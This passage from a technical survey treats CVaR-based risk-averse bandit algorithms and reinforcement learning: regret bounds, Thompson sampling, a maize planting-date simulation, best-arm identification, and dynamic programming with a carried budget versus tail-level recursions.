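Over all rounds, the 1/n terms add up to about A ln K. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the 1/√n terms add up to at most about √(AK ln K). Since ln K is smaller than L, the total is at most √10·√(AK/α)·L + 16AL²/α. An inexact search for the best threshold can add √(AK/(2α)), which still leaves the coefficient of √(AK/α)·L below 4. The error bound does not apply to the first 25L pulls of each arm, but these add at most 25AL to the regret in total, and the second term is loose enough to cover this.

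On the problem where CVaR-UCB has a regret of 157,000, Bernstein-UCB with δ = 0.05 pulls the bad arm only about 7,000 times in a million rounds, for a regret of roughly 6,000.

### Three million rounds

For that run, the theorem's bound is 1.97 million, nearly twice the number of rounds, K. Regret can never exceed K, so a bound above K is uninformative. With two arms, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the Bernstein-UCB bound first drops below K at about 2.9 million rounds. At three million rounds, L is 18.6 and the bound is 2.93 million, the sum of a leading term of 1.82 million and a second term of 1.11 million. At a hundred million rounds, the bound is 14% of K.

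The table gives the number of rounds at which each bound becomes informative for two arms. (The CVaR-UCB bound is on the expected regret, while the Bernstein-UCB bound holds with probability 95%.)

| Tail level α | CVaR-UCB | Bernstein-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35,000 | 210,000 |
| 0.01 | 5 million | 2.9 million |
| 0.001 | 660 million | 37 million |

At α = 0.1, the algorithm with the worse rate has the better guarantee because its constants are smaller. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' remark that CVaR-UCB may do better in practice when α is not close to 0.

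At three million rounds, the minimax lower bound is only about 265, so the upper bound is 11,000 times larger. The two bounds scale the same way with A, K and α, up to logarithms, but the gap is too wide to show how large regret would be in any run of practical length. One easy improvement to the upper bound is to sum the 1/√n terms directly, which gives 2√(AK) instead of √(AK ln K) and cuts the leading term at three million rounds by about half.

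### What the algorithms do in simulations

The bounds also don't show which algorithm does better on a typical problem. Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.6 and arm 2 always gives 0.5, again with α = 0.01 and a million rounds. CVaR-UCB needs about fifteen pulls of each arm before both indexes equal the true values, so its regret is about 1.5. The Bernstein-UCB bonus doesn't account for the fact that the rewards never vary, so the learner pulls arm 2 about 147,000 times, for a regret of nearly 15,000.

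Tamkin and colleagues' simulations used arms with truncated normal rewards, which are closer to this example than to rare zeros. According to Liang's slides, they compared CVaR-UCB with U-UCB, Brown-UCB, a best-arm identification algorithm, and an ε-greedy learner that explores at random in 10% of rounds. CVaR-UCB performed best on average over fifteen runs. They also ran ε-greedy with many starting values and decay rates for the exploration probability, and report that a good schedule is not easy to find. Another experiment varied the number of arms in a problem with a single good arm and measured regret after 3,500 pulls. The CVaR-UCB bound takes ten times as many pulls to become informative for two arms at α = 0.1, so no one could have predicted the outcome from theorems of this kind.

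Cassel and colleagues had analysed U-UCB for proxy regret, so Tamkin and colleagues checked whether comparing it with CVaR-UCB was unfair. They proved proxy-regret bounds of the same order in K and α for both algorithms, and concluded that the choice of objective did not explain CVaR-UCB's advantage.

Baudry and colleagues later compared CVaR-UCB and U-UCB on a maize-planting simulator and on synthetic problems. CVaR-UCB generally had lower regret than U-UCB, but Thompson sampling, which randomises its estimates instead of adding a bonus, beat both. Baudry and colleagues attribute the weakness of the UCB algorithms to "non-optimized confidence bounds". None of these experiments included Bernstein-UCB, which appeared in 2023. Wang and colleagues analysed it but did not simulate it.

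### Unbounded rewards and continuous arms

All of these algorithms need a known range for the rewards. *Pareto Optimal Risk-Agnostic Distributional Bandits with Heavy-Tail Rewards* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement. Its confidence intervals bound the Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true reward distributions, which is the area between their distribution functions. The intervals apply to any risk measure that changes by at most a constant times this distance, and for CVaR the constant is 1/α.

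The rate √(AK/α) is uninformative when the learner chooses from a continuum of actions, such as doses or prices, because A is infinite. Learning is then possible only if the reward of one action gives information about the rewards of others. Kernel bandits formalise this with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two actions are. *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits* (Dey, Bhore and Ghosh, 2026) reports that a 2022 paper proved near-optimal bounds for UCB algorithms in this setting under CVaR.

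Dey and colleagues study cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice that distorts probabilities with a weight function w. For nonnegative rewards, the value of an action is the area under w(P(reward > z)) as a function of z. Setting w(p) = p gives the mean, and for rewards between 0 and 1, setting w(p) = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α) gives CVaR.

In their model, a reward is an unknown mean f(a) plus noise whose distribution may depend on the action a. Their algorithm fits f by least squares and keeps every function consistent with the data. It then plays the action with the highest distorted value under any of these functions. If the learner knows the noise distributions, the regret is of order √(K·d·ln N) up to logarithms, the same as for average reward. Here d is the Eluder dimension, which measures how many actions can still give surprising results after the learner has tried others,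 and N is the number of functions needed to approximate the class closely.

Risk aversion adds nothing to this rate. For CVaR, this is because adding a constant to a return adds the same constant to its CVaR, so the CVaR of an action is f(a) plus the CVaR of its noise. The learner already knows the CVaR of the noise and only has to learn the mean f(a). The 1/α lower bound uses two arms that differ in their probability of returning zero, and a learner that knows the noise doesn't have that uncertainty.

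If the learner must also estimate the noise distribution, the bound gains a term that grows as 1/p_min, where p_min is the lowest density of the noise anywhere in its range. The bound holds for every weight function, so it doesn't contain α. But a long, thin tail of bad outcomes makes p_min small and the bound large, and a gap between the ordinary outcomes and a rare disaster makes p_min zero, which violates the assumption that it is positive.

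## How does regret grow on one fixed bandit problem?

The minimax rate √(AK/α) describes the hardest bandit for each number of rounds K, and the arms of that bandit get closer together as K grows. If the arms stay the same, regret can grow much more slowly, in proportion to ln K, which rises only from 13.8 to 20.7 as K goes from a million to a billion. Regret on a fixed problem then depends mostly on the factor multiplying ln K. That factor depends on the arms' whole reward distributions and usually grows as α shrinks, though not on every problem.

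### Ruling out that a poor arm is the best one

A learner that has seen only a few rewards from a poor arm can't be sure the arm is poor. Baudry and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound on regret, adapting a classical result of Lai and Robbins for average reward. They consider learners whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of K on every bandit with reward distributions from a fixed class. This excludes learners that do well on one bandit by luck, such as one that always plays arm 1.

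Let ν be the reward distribution of a poor arm, and let D be the smallest KL divergence from ν to any distribution in the class whose CVaR is at least the best arm's. As K grows, the expected number of pulls of the poor arm is at least about

ln K / D,

and each of these pulls adds the arm's gap Δ to the regret.

The proof replaces the poor arm's distribution with the nearby one that would make it the best arm. After n pulls of that arm, the log-likelihoods of the data under the two problems differ by about nD. Anything the learner almost always does in the first problem therefore still happens in the second with probability of about exp(−nD). If n is only 90% of (ln K)/D, the learner neglects the best arm in the second problem for almost all K rounds with probability of about K^(−0.9), so its expected regret there is of order K^0.1. The condition on the learner rules out regret that grows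 as a power of K.

Take a poor arm that pays 0 with probability α and 1 otherwise, so its CVaR is 0, and suppose the best arm has a CVaR of 0.5. To reach 0.5, the poor arm would have to fail with probability α/2. The divergence between the two failure rates is

D = α ln 2 + (1 − α) ln( (1 − α)/(1 − α/2) ),

which is about 0.19α when α is small.

| Tail level α | Failure rates to tell apart | Pulls per unit of ln K | Pulls at K = 1 million |
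|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% and 5% | 48 | 670 |
| 0.01 | 1% and 0.5% | 514 | 7,100 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% and 0.05% | 5,174 | 71,500 |

The last column is only a guide, because the theorem describes the limit of large K. The numbers assume that the arm's reward is either 0 or 1, but they stay the same if the class contains every distribution on [0, 1], because an alternative that moved some probability to rewards in between would be easier to distinguish from the real arm and would have a lower CVaR.

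Compared with these figures, the confidence-bound algorithms have room to improve. If the best arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and α = 0.01, CVaR-UCB pulls the poor arm about 566,000 times in a million rounds. Bernstein-UCB with δ = 0.05 pulls it about 17,000 times, which is 2.4 times the number in the table.

On some problems a small α makes learning easier. Suppose one arm always pays 0.6, another always pays 0.5, and the class contains every distribution on [0, 1]. For the second arm to have a CVaR of 0.6, it would have to pay 0.5 with probability at most 0.8α, because at most four fifths of its tail could be 0.5 even if the rest were 1. At α = 0.01 that probability is 0.008, so one reward of 0.5 is strong evidence that the arm's CVaR is below 0.6. D is ln(1/0.008) ≈ 4.8, and about three pulls of the second arm are enough for a million rounds. For average reward, it takes about 62 pulls.

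The logarithmic bound is consistent with the minimax rate. For the failing arm and a small gap Δ, D is about αΔ²/2, so the regret is about 2 ln K/(αΔ). This estimate grows as the gap shrinks, but the regret can't exceed KΔ, the regret of playing the poor arm in every round. The two amounts are equal when Δ is about √(2 ln K/(αK)), where the regret is √(2K ln K/α), which is the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor.

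### Thompson sampling for CVaR

In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's possible reward distributions. In each round it draws one candidate per arm and plays the arm whose candidate has the highest CVaR. Baudry and colleagues give two versions, both based on algorithms Riou and Honda designed for average reward.

The first, M-CVTS, is for arms whose rewards come from a known finite list. For each arm, the learner counts how often it has seen each reward, starting every count at one. It then draws a set of probabilities for the rewards from the Dirichlet distribution with these counts, which concentrates around the observed frequencies as the counts grow.

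The second, B-CVTS, is for continuous rewards between 0 and a known upper limit. The learner keeps a list for each arm, which starts with only the upper limit, and adds every reward it receives from that arm. In each round, it draws random weights for each list's entries, uniformly from all sets of weights that sum to one, and computes the CVaR of the reweighted list.

Both algorithms match the lower bound, including its constant. After n pulls of a poor arm, the chance that its random draw has a CVaR above the best arm's is about exp(−nD), with the same D as in the lower bound. The learner no longer pulls the arm regularly once this chance is near 1/K, which happens after about (ln K)/D pulls. For the failing arm at α = 0.01, the chance is about one in a million after 7,100 pulls.

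To prove this, Baudry and colleagues split the pulls of a poor arm into two groups. In the first, the arm's sample resembles its true distribution, but its draw is too high by chance. These pulls produce the ln K/D term. In the second, the sample is misleading or the best arm's own draw is too low, and the expected number of these pulls stays bounded as K grows. The first group is harder to analyse for CVaR than for average reward. CVaR is a maximum over thresholds, so the set of distributions with a CVaR above a target isn't convex, and the usual estimate for Dirichlet draws needs convexity. They divide the set into convex pieces, one for each possible threshold, and bound each piece separately.

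B-CVTS adds the upper limit on rewards to each arm's list so that a good arm can recover from an unlucky start. Suppose α = 0.01, the upper limit is 1, the best arm's first reward is 0, and the learner already knows that another arm has a CVaR of 0.5. The best arm's sampled CVaR exceeds 0.5 only if the 0 gets a weight below 0.005, so the learner waits 200 rounds on average before trying it again. If the second reward is 1, the next wait is about 100 rounds. The total delay is over a thousand rounds, but without the added entry the arm would never be tried again, because reweighting a single 0 always gives 0.

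Delays like this don't grow with K, so they are part of the theorems' lower-order terms. The theorems give no explicit size for these terms, which can grow as α shrinks. The theorems concern expected regret, so an algorithm that meets the logarithmic bound can still have very large regret in rare runs.

### Ten thousand simulated harvests

Baudry and colleagues tested B-CVTS on the crop simulator DSSAT. The arms were four planting dates for rain-fed maize on shallow sandy soil, and experts set the upper limit on yield at 10 tonnes per hectare. The yield distributions have several peaks, including one near zero for failed harvests, so a standard family such as the normal distribution would fit them badly.

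The latest date, day 102 of the year, has the best CVaR at all three tail levels tested (5%, 20% and 80%), while day 87 has the best average. The table gives the regret after 10,000 rounds, in tonnes per hectare. The last column gives the regret of choosing dates at random, calculated from the CVaRs that Baudry and colleagues report.

| Tail level α | B-CVTS | CVaR-UCB | U-UCB | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
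| 0.05 | 192 | 760 | 3,128 | 3,200 |
| 0.2 | 202 | 1,024 | 4,867 | 6,030 |
| 0.8 | 287 | 888 | 1,411 | 3,700 |

At α = 0.05, U-UCB did hardly better than random choice, and B-CVTS had a quarter of CVaR-UCB's regret. The paper reports 64 runs in the text but 1,040 in the table. The standard deviations are at most 17, however, so the ranking isn't in doubt.

In a synthetic test with 30 arms at α = 0.05, the regret of B-CVTS was 211 after 10,000 rounds, 237 after 20,000 and 264 after 40,000. Each doubling of the number of rounds K added about 26, as expected if regret grows logarithmically in K. The regret of CVaR-UCB over the same runs was 2,016, 3,781 and 6,894, which is close to proportional to K. In another test at α = 0.01, the regret of both confidence-bound algorithms was still growing roughly linearly at the end of the run.

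B-CVTS needs an upper limit on rewards, which users may have to guess. Baudry and colleagues found that a cautious overestimate had little effect on regret. The lower bound is consistent with this. For the failing arm in the first table, raising the limit from 1 to any larger number leaves D unchanged, because rewards above the worst fraction α don't enter CVaR.

One round is one growing season, so a single farmer could never play 10,000 rounds. Baudry and colleagues suggest learning in the simulator first, then refining the advice across many farmers at once. They leave open how to choose such batches well.

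### Normal and sub-Gaussian rewards

When rewards are known to be normally distributed, a learner can compute the tail from the mean and the standard deviation σ, which every reward helps to estimate. The CVaR of a normal return is its mean minus cσ, where c is 1.75 at α = 0.1 and 2.67 at α = 0.01. Expanding the KL divergence for a small gap Δ gives a lower bound of about (2 + c²)σ² ln K/Δ² on the number of pulls of a poor arm. The table compares this bound with the one for arms that fail with probability α.

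| Tail level α | Normal arms, in units of σ² ln K/Δ² | Failing arms, in units of ln K/Δ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 9.1 | 198 |
| 0.001 | 13.3 | 1,998 |

For normal arms, regret grows only like ln(1/α) as α shrinks. This slow growth depends entirely on the arms being normal, since an arm that looks normal but produces a very large loss once in 500 pulls will have a far worse CVaR than the one calculated from a fitted normal curve.

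Chang and colleagues designed CVaR-TS for this setting. It looks for the arm with the lowest average loss among those whose risk is within a set limit. If no arm meets the limit, it looks for the arm with the lowest CVaR of loss, and its regret is then the ordinary CVaR regret. For each arm, the algorithm samples a mean and a variance from the posterior and computes the CVaR of the resulting normal distribution. Its regret bound is logarithmic in the number of rounds, and in simulations it had lower regret than two confidence-bound algorithms.

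Chang and colleagues' formula for the CVaR of a normal loss appears to be wrong. In the notation used here, it multiplies the mean by (1 − α)/α, which is 19 at α = 0.05, whereas the definition of CVaR earlier in their paper gives the mean plus cσ. At that α, a loss with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 has a CVaR of 4.1, and a loss with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 has a CVaR of 2.6, so the second is safer. The formula gives 4.1 and 11.6, which makes the first look safer. The algorithm and the gaps in the regret bound both use this formula. Chang and colleagues also use it to conclude that the problem becomes risk-neutral as α goes to 0, although the true CVaR depends more and more on the standard deviation.

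In the June 2026 preprint *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards*, Chang (2026) claims that a variant of B-CVTS meets the lower bound, including the constant, for rewards with no upper limit. The rewards must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution. Their density must also stay below some fixed value, which excludes rewards that can only be 0 or 1. The result covers CVaR and any other risk measure that changes continuously with the distribution.

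The main idea of the proof is to group the observed rewards into a fixed number of bins. The bins' total weights still follow a Dirichlet distribution, but its dimension no longer grows with the number of rewards. This keeps the error factors small enough for the exponential term to dominate.

Without an upper limit on rewards, the learner has no value to put on each arm's list at the start, so it pulls every arm once and uses only observed rewards. One bad first reward can then make it neglect the best arm, a problem that the extra entry in B-CVTS prevents. For example, two normal arms with standard deviation 1 and means 1 and 0 have CVaRs of −0.75 and −1.75 at α = 0.1. The first reward from the better arm has about a 0.3% chance of being below −1.75. If it is, the arm's score stays at that value until the learner pulls the arm again, which happens only if the other arm's random score falls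 even lower.

Chang argues that this must happen soon because its probability is positive in each round, but one of the preprint's own lemmas implies that this probability shrinks exponentially as the other arm collects pulls, so the wait can last forever. Expected regret then grows in proportion to K, and the theorem for rewards unbounded above looks false as stated. The version for bounded rewards avoids this problem by keeping the upper limit on each list. The preprint's simulations could easily miss such a rare event in 200 trials, and the only simulation with normal arms measured the Sharpe ratio (mean divided by standard deviation), not CVaR.

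### Stopping with a recommendation

A learner that only has to name the best arm at the end needs a different plan from one that minimises regret. It has to estimate the best arm accurately too, since its estimate for that arm may be too high.

Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja (2021), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures*, give an algorithm for fixed-confidence best-arm identification. It finds the arm with the lowest CVaR of loss, quantile, or weighted sum of CVaR and mean, and errs with probability at most δ. As δ goes to 0, its expected number of samples matches the minimum for any such algorithm.

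Ahmadipour and Garivier (2025), in *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits*, summarise the general framework. Any algorithm with error probability δ needs on average at least

ln(1/(4δ)) / T

samples, where T is the evidence that an average pull provides when the learner divides its pulls among the arms in the best possible way. To compute T for a given division, one looks for the bandit that is hardest to distinguish from the real one although a different arm is best in it.

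For example, suppose one arm fails with probability α/2 and the other with probability α, so their CVaRs are 0.5 and 0. Then 1/T is about 217 at α = 0.1 and 2,330 at α = 0.01. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 350 pulls at α = 0.1 and 3,750 at α = 0.01. The best allocation gives about 53% of the pulls to the better arm. An algorithm that minimised regret would pull the worse arm far less often, so it would take much longer to identify the better arm with the same confidence.

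The optimal division of pulls depends on the unknown distributions, so a "track-and-stop" algorithm estimates it as it goes. In each round the learner computes the best division for the data so far and pulls arms to stay close to it. It stops when the evidence against every bandit with a different best arm passes a threshold that depends on δ. For CVaR, one of the two searches for the alternative that is hardest to rule out is non-convex. Agrawal and colleagues also had to prove new error bounds that hold in all rounds simultaneously, because the learner decides when to stop based on its data.

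Ahmadipour and Garivier extend the method to entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) for outcomes between 0 and 1, and prove a matching asymptotic guarantee. Under CVaR, an adversary can multiply each outcome's probability by at most 1/α, whereas under EVaR it can change the distribution by a KL divergence of at most ln(1/α), which allows rare bad outcomes to become much more likely. For the arm that pays 0 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, at α = 0.1, CVaR is 0.5 and EVaR is about 0.11. EVaR is never higher than CVaR, so an arm that is acceptable by EVaR is also acceptable by CVaR.

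### When losses have no known limit

A learner cannot guarantee a fixed confidence level without some limit on the tails of the losses. However many harmless outcomes an arm has produced, it could still have a loss too rare to have appeared yet but large enough to greatly raise its CVaR. A learner that must be right with probability 1 − δ on every such arm could therefore never stop sampling. The result of Agrawal and colleagues covers heavy-tailed losses, but it still requires moment conditions, which Baudry and colleagues describe as weak.

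Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan's *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* avoids the difficulty by fixing the number of pulls in advance. It assumes that the loss, raised to some power p above 1, has a finite mean, but the learner does not know p, that mean or the gaps between arms. The proofs also need a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function, so the theorem does not cover arms whose only outcomes are 0 and 1.

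The learner clips every loss to the range from −b to b and takes the empirical CVaR of the clipped values. Earlier estimators of the mean set extreme values to zero, which for CVaR would remove the worst losses from the tail. Clipping keeps them in the tail at size b. A small b makes the estimate too favourable and a large b makes it noisy, so b grows as n^q, where n is the number of pulls and q is between 0 and 1/2. The learner either pulls all arms equally often or works in phases, dropping the arm with the worst estimate after each phase.

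With equal pulls, the probability of choosing the wrong arm by CVaR is at most of order

exp( −γ K^(1−2q) ),

where γ depends on the arms. If the learner knew p, the moment and the gap, it could fix b in advance and the exponent would be proportional to K. Kagrecha and colleagues found in simulations that their algorithms performed about as well as ones that had this information.

The theorem applies only after a number of pulls that the learner can't compute. For example, with a mean squared loss of at most 1, α = 0.01, a gap of 0.1 and q = 1/4, the guarantee starts after about 4 × 10¹⁵ pulls of each arm. The rate for heavy-tailed losses with finite variance suggests about a million. With a larger q, the guarantee starts earlier but the error falls more slowly. Mulumudi and colleagues show that a truncated CVaR estimate reaches the optimal rate when the learner chooses from a fixed data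 set, so cutting off extreme losses isn't the reason the guarantee starts so late.

A learner that doesn't know how heavy the reward tails are also can't have both the best worst-case rate and logarithmic regret on fixed problems. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) proves this for average reward, the case α = 1. Suppose rewards have finite variance but the learner doesn't know a bound on their second moment. If its worst-case regret grows as W(K), its regret on fixed problems must grow at least as fast as (K/W(K))², up to a constant. A learner with the usual worst-case rate √K would therefore have regret proportional to K on fixed problems. A learner with logarithmic regret on fixed problems would have worst-case regret of at least order K/√(ln K), which is almost linear in K.

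## Why must an agent remember its past rewards to optimise CVaR?

To optimise CVaR in an episode with several steps, an agent must choose actions that depend on the rewards it has already received. This is true even if the agent knows every transition probability, as the agents in this section do.

The usual way to optimise average reward is dynamic programming, which finds the best action and its value in each state at the last step, uses those values to find the best actions at the step before, and works back to the start. This relies on the principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any state the plan reaches. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) gives a small example in which the principle fails for static CVaR, the CVaR of the whole episode's return judged from the start. Two plans tie for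 the best CVaR at α = 0.5, although one incurs a needless cost at its second step. The cost affects only the better half of outcomes, which CVaR at that level ignores.

### Four plans

In this example, the failure affects the CVaR itself. Let α = 0.6, and let the first reward be 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. After either first reward, the agent chooses between a safe reward of 0.2 and a gamble that gives 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so there are four plans.

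| After 0 | After 0.5 | Returns (probabilities) | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gamble | safe | 0 (0.2), 0.5 (0.3), 0.7 (0.5) | 0.50 | 0.367 |
| gamble | gamble | 0 (0.2), 0.5 (0.5), 1 (0.3) | 0.55 | 0.333 |
| safe | safe | 0.2 (0.5), 0.7 (0.5) | 0.45 | 0.283 |
| safe | gamble | 0.2 (0.5), 0.5 (0.2), 1 (0.3) | 0.50 | 0.250 |

For the plan in the first row, the worst 60% of episodes consist of the 20% that return 0, the 30% that return 0.5 and a further 10% that return 0.7. Their average return is (0 + 0.15 + 0.07)/0.6 = 0.367.

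An agent that forgets the first reward has to treat both cases alike, so its best CVaR is 0.333, which it gets by always gambling. Choosing randomly between the two actions doesn't help, because at any threshold b, a mixture's value in the CVaR formula is the weighted average of the two plans' values. The maximum over b therefore can't exceed the better plan's CVaR.

The first reward matters because it determines what share of the outcomes that follow it fall in the tail. Under the best plan, every episode that starts with 0 is among the worst 60%, so all the gamble's outcomes count and its average of 0.3 beats the safe 0.2. Of the episodes that start with 0.5, only the worst fifth are in the tail. The worst fifth of the gamble's outcomes are all 0, so the safe reward is better.

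Now suppose that the agent recomputes at the second step and maximises the CVaR of the remaining reward, again at α = 0.6. The worst 60% of the gamble's outcomes are two thirds zeros and one third 0.5, an average of 0.167. The agent therefore takes the safe 0.2 whatever the first reward was, and its CVaR for the whole episode is 0.283. The agent is time-inconsistent because it abandons its original plan after a first reward of 0, even though the plan already allowed for that reward. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) calls the original plan's objective "precommitted" CVaR, and uses "fixed" CVaR for applying the same α to the remaining reward at each step.

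### Carrying a budget

Bäuerle and Ott's solution starts from the threshold formula for CVaR. The best CVaR is a maximum over policies of a maximum over thresholds, and two maximisations can change places:

best CVaR = max over b of { b − (lowest achievable E[(b − X)⁺]) / α }

For a fixed threshold b, the agent only has to minimise the expected shortfall of its total reward below b. After it receives a reward r, this shortfall equals the shortfall of the remaining rewards below b − r. The agent can therefore replace its whole history of rewards with one number, the budget, which is b minus the rewards so far. Bäuerle and Ott call the budget a "sufficient statistic".

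With the budget as part of the state, dynamic programming works again. Wang and colleagues write the recursion for episodes of H steps. Let V_h(s, b) be the lowest expected shortfall from step h onwards, in state s with budget b. Then

V_{H+1}(s, b) = b⁺

V_h(s, b) = min over actions of E[ V_{h+1}(s′, b − r) ]

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. Bäuerle and Ott also allow discounting, in which case the remaining budget is divided by the discount factor at every step.

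In the example, take b = 0.7. After a first reward of 0, the budget is 0.7. The safe action leaves a shortfall of 0.5, while the gamble leaves an average of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the agent gambles. After a first reward of 0.5, the budget is 0.2. The safe action leaves no shortfall, while the gamble leaves an average of 0.08, so the agent takes the safe action. The average shortfall over both cases is 0.2. This plan is the best one, and its CVaR is 0.7 − 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.367.

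We still need to check that no other threshold gives a higher value. The best threshold for any plan is a quantile of its return, so we only need to check the five possible returns.

| b | After 0 | After 0.5 | Expected shortfall | b − shortfall/0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | either | either | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | safe | either | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | gamble | either | 0.1 | 0.333 |
| 0.7 | gamble | safe | 0.2 | 0.367 |
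| 1 | gamble | gamble | 0.45 | 0.25 |

"Either" marks cases where the budget is 0 or negative. The return can then no longer fall short of b, so the actions tie in the recursion, and a sensible implementation would break the tie by average reward.

Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, split the final penalty across the steps, assigning each step the change it causes in the penalty. When rewards are nonnegative, this is the same as counting them only until their total reaches b. With b = 0.7 and a first reward of 0.5, only the next 0.2 counts. The safe action earns that 0.2 for certain, and the gamble earns it 60% of the time. The agent then maximises an ordinary average in a larger decision process, so standard methods apply, including those for learning when the transition probabilities are unknown.

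An agent that fixes b and updates its budget is also time-consistent. If it recomputes its policy at the second step with the budget it has left, it makes the same decisions as before. Bäuerle and Ott suggest using b instead of α to specify how cautious the agent should be.

They illustrate the method with a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five games, each won with probability 0.8, staking any whole number of units on each. The gambler's capital already reflects past winnings, so the gambler only also needs to remember the threshold chosen at the start. At α = 0.877, the best policy stakes everything each time and ends with either 160 or nothing. At α = 0.025, the best policy never bets. At α = 0.508, the best policy's worst outcomes average about 12.3 in simulation, compared with 5 for never betting and 0 for always staking everything.

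### Searching for the threshold

For a single arm, the expression inside the threshold formula is concave in b. Bäuerle and Ott point out that it may not be concave when there is a choice of policies, because a different policy may be best at each b. In the four-plan example at α = 0.4, the expression rises to 0.2 at b = 0.2, falls to 0.167 at b = 1/3 and rises again to 0.25 at b = 0.5. A search that increases b from 0 until the value falls would stop at b = 0.2 and always play safe, with a CVaR of 0.2 instead of 0.25.

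A grid of budgets avoids this. The expression can't rise faster than b, so the best point on a grid with spacing 0.01 is within 0.01 of the optimum. One backward pass computes the shortfall for every budget on the grid, but it needs about a hundred times as many states. The recursion doesn't contain α, so the same pass works for every tail level, and only the choice of starting budget changes.

### Carrying a risk level

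Chow and colleagues used a different extra variable, the tail level that applies to the rest of the episode. In the example this level was 1 after a first reward of 0 and 0.2 after a first reward of 0.5. It always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the range of the budget depends on the rewards, and they took this as a computational advantage. They built on a decomposition theorem by Pflug and Pichler, which for returns reads:

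CVaR_α(X) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) · CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(X given s′)

The sum runs over the next states s′, and ξ are the reweighting factors from the dual definition. For the best plan in the example, ξ is 5/3 after a reward of 0 and 1/3 after a reward of 0.5, which gives ½ × 5/3 × 0.3 + ½ × 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.367, as expected.

The theorem evaluates a given policy. To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues also maximised over actions inside the recursion, separately for each state and tail level, and claimed that the result was optimal. Several later algorithms relied on this claim. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved it false in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*.

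Their counterexample has α = 0.5 and two equally likely starting states. In the first state, the agent chooses between a reward of 0 and a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, the reward is always 10. If the agent gambles, the worst half of outcomes averages −14, and if it doesn't, the worst half averages 0. The best CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

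The four-plan example doesn't reveal the error, because there the recursion happens to give the correct 0.367. The error comes from the order of moves. In the dual definition, the agent fixes a policy and an adversary then chooses the worst reweighting. In the recursion, the agent chooses its action after seeing the tail level that the adversary has assigned to the state. Against an agent that never gambles, the adversary would put all the weight on the first state, for a mean of 0. But that raises the tail level there to 1, where the gamble is worth its mean of 40. The recursion lets the agent switch to the gamble, so the adversary does best with a weight of 0.6 on the first state, where the two actions are worth the same. The result is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A real agent can't change its action in response to a reweighting that exists only in the calculation. Because the actions tie, the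 algorithm could also return the gamble, which has a CVaR of −14. A finer grid of tail levels doesn't fix the error.

The budget method avoids this problem because it swaps the order of two maximisations, which is always allowed, rather than of a maximum and a minimum. Hau and colleagues show that, for the same reason, a recursion over tail levels does work for the quantile, which they write as a maximum over the ways of dividing up the tail level. For entropic value-at-risk, a published recursion of this type fails even when the policy is fixed.

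Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, show that the dual recursion evaluates a policy exactly if its actions depend only on the current state. If they depend on the tail level, the recursion can overestimate the policy's CVaR but never underestimates it, so maximising the recursion's value favours policies that it overestimates. They also show that one policy indexed by tail level can't be optimal for every starting level. In a decision process with three actions, starting from α = 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 leads to the same state with the same tail level of 0.5, yet each start requires a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each tail level of interest. This advice is sound for methods that track a tail level, but an exact budget recursion covers all levels, because the starting budget distinguishes the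 three cases.

### Applying CVaR at every step

Another way to restore dynamic programming is to change the objective. Under iterated CVaR, the agent applies CVaR afresh at every step to the value of what follows. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal values by

V_h(s) = max over actions of { r(s, a) + CVaR_α(V_{h+1}(s′)) }

with a value of 0 after the last step. The recursion needs no extra variable, and some optimal policy depends only on the state and the step. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020), earlier work had shown that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that iterate static ones.

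In the four-plan example, under iterated CVaR, the gamble is worth 0.167 at the second step and the safe action 0.2. Always playing safe has the best iterated CVaR, at 0.283, and the plan with the best static CVaR ranks third on that measure, at 0.256. The two objectives favour different actions after a bad start. Gambling there is better for static CVaR because the whole branch is already in the tail, but it brings a 20% chance that the episode returns 0, whereas always playing safe never returns less than 0.2.

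Static CVaR therefore protects against bad totals and lets a good outcome at one step make up for a bad one at another. Du and colleagues consider it suitable where bad situations cause larger losses but aren't fatal, as in finance. Iterated CVaR is meant to protect against bad outcomes at every step. Their example is an unmanned helicopter that must not crash even though its sensors or controls may fail at any moment.

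*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that this protection makes the objective more pessimistic and harder to interpret. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and each independently gives a reward of 0.1 with probability 95% and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.1, the static CVaR is 0.80. The iterated CVaR is 0.5, because at every step half of the worst tenth of outcomes are failures. Only about one episode in 16,000 has a return of 0.5 or less. The two objectives agree at α = 1 and in the limit as α goes to 0.

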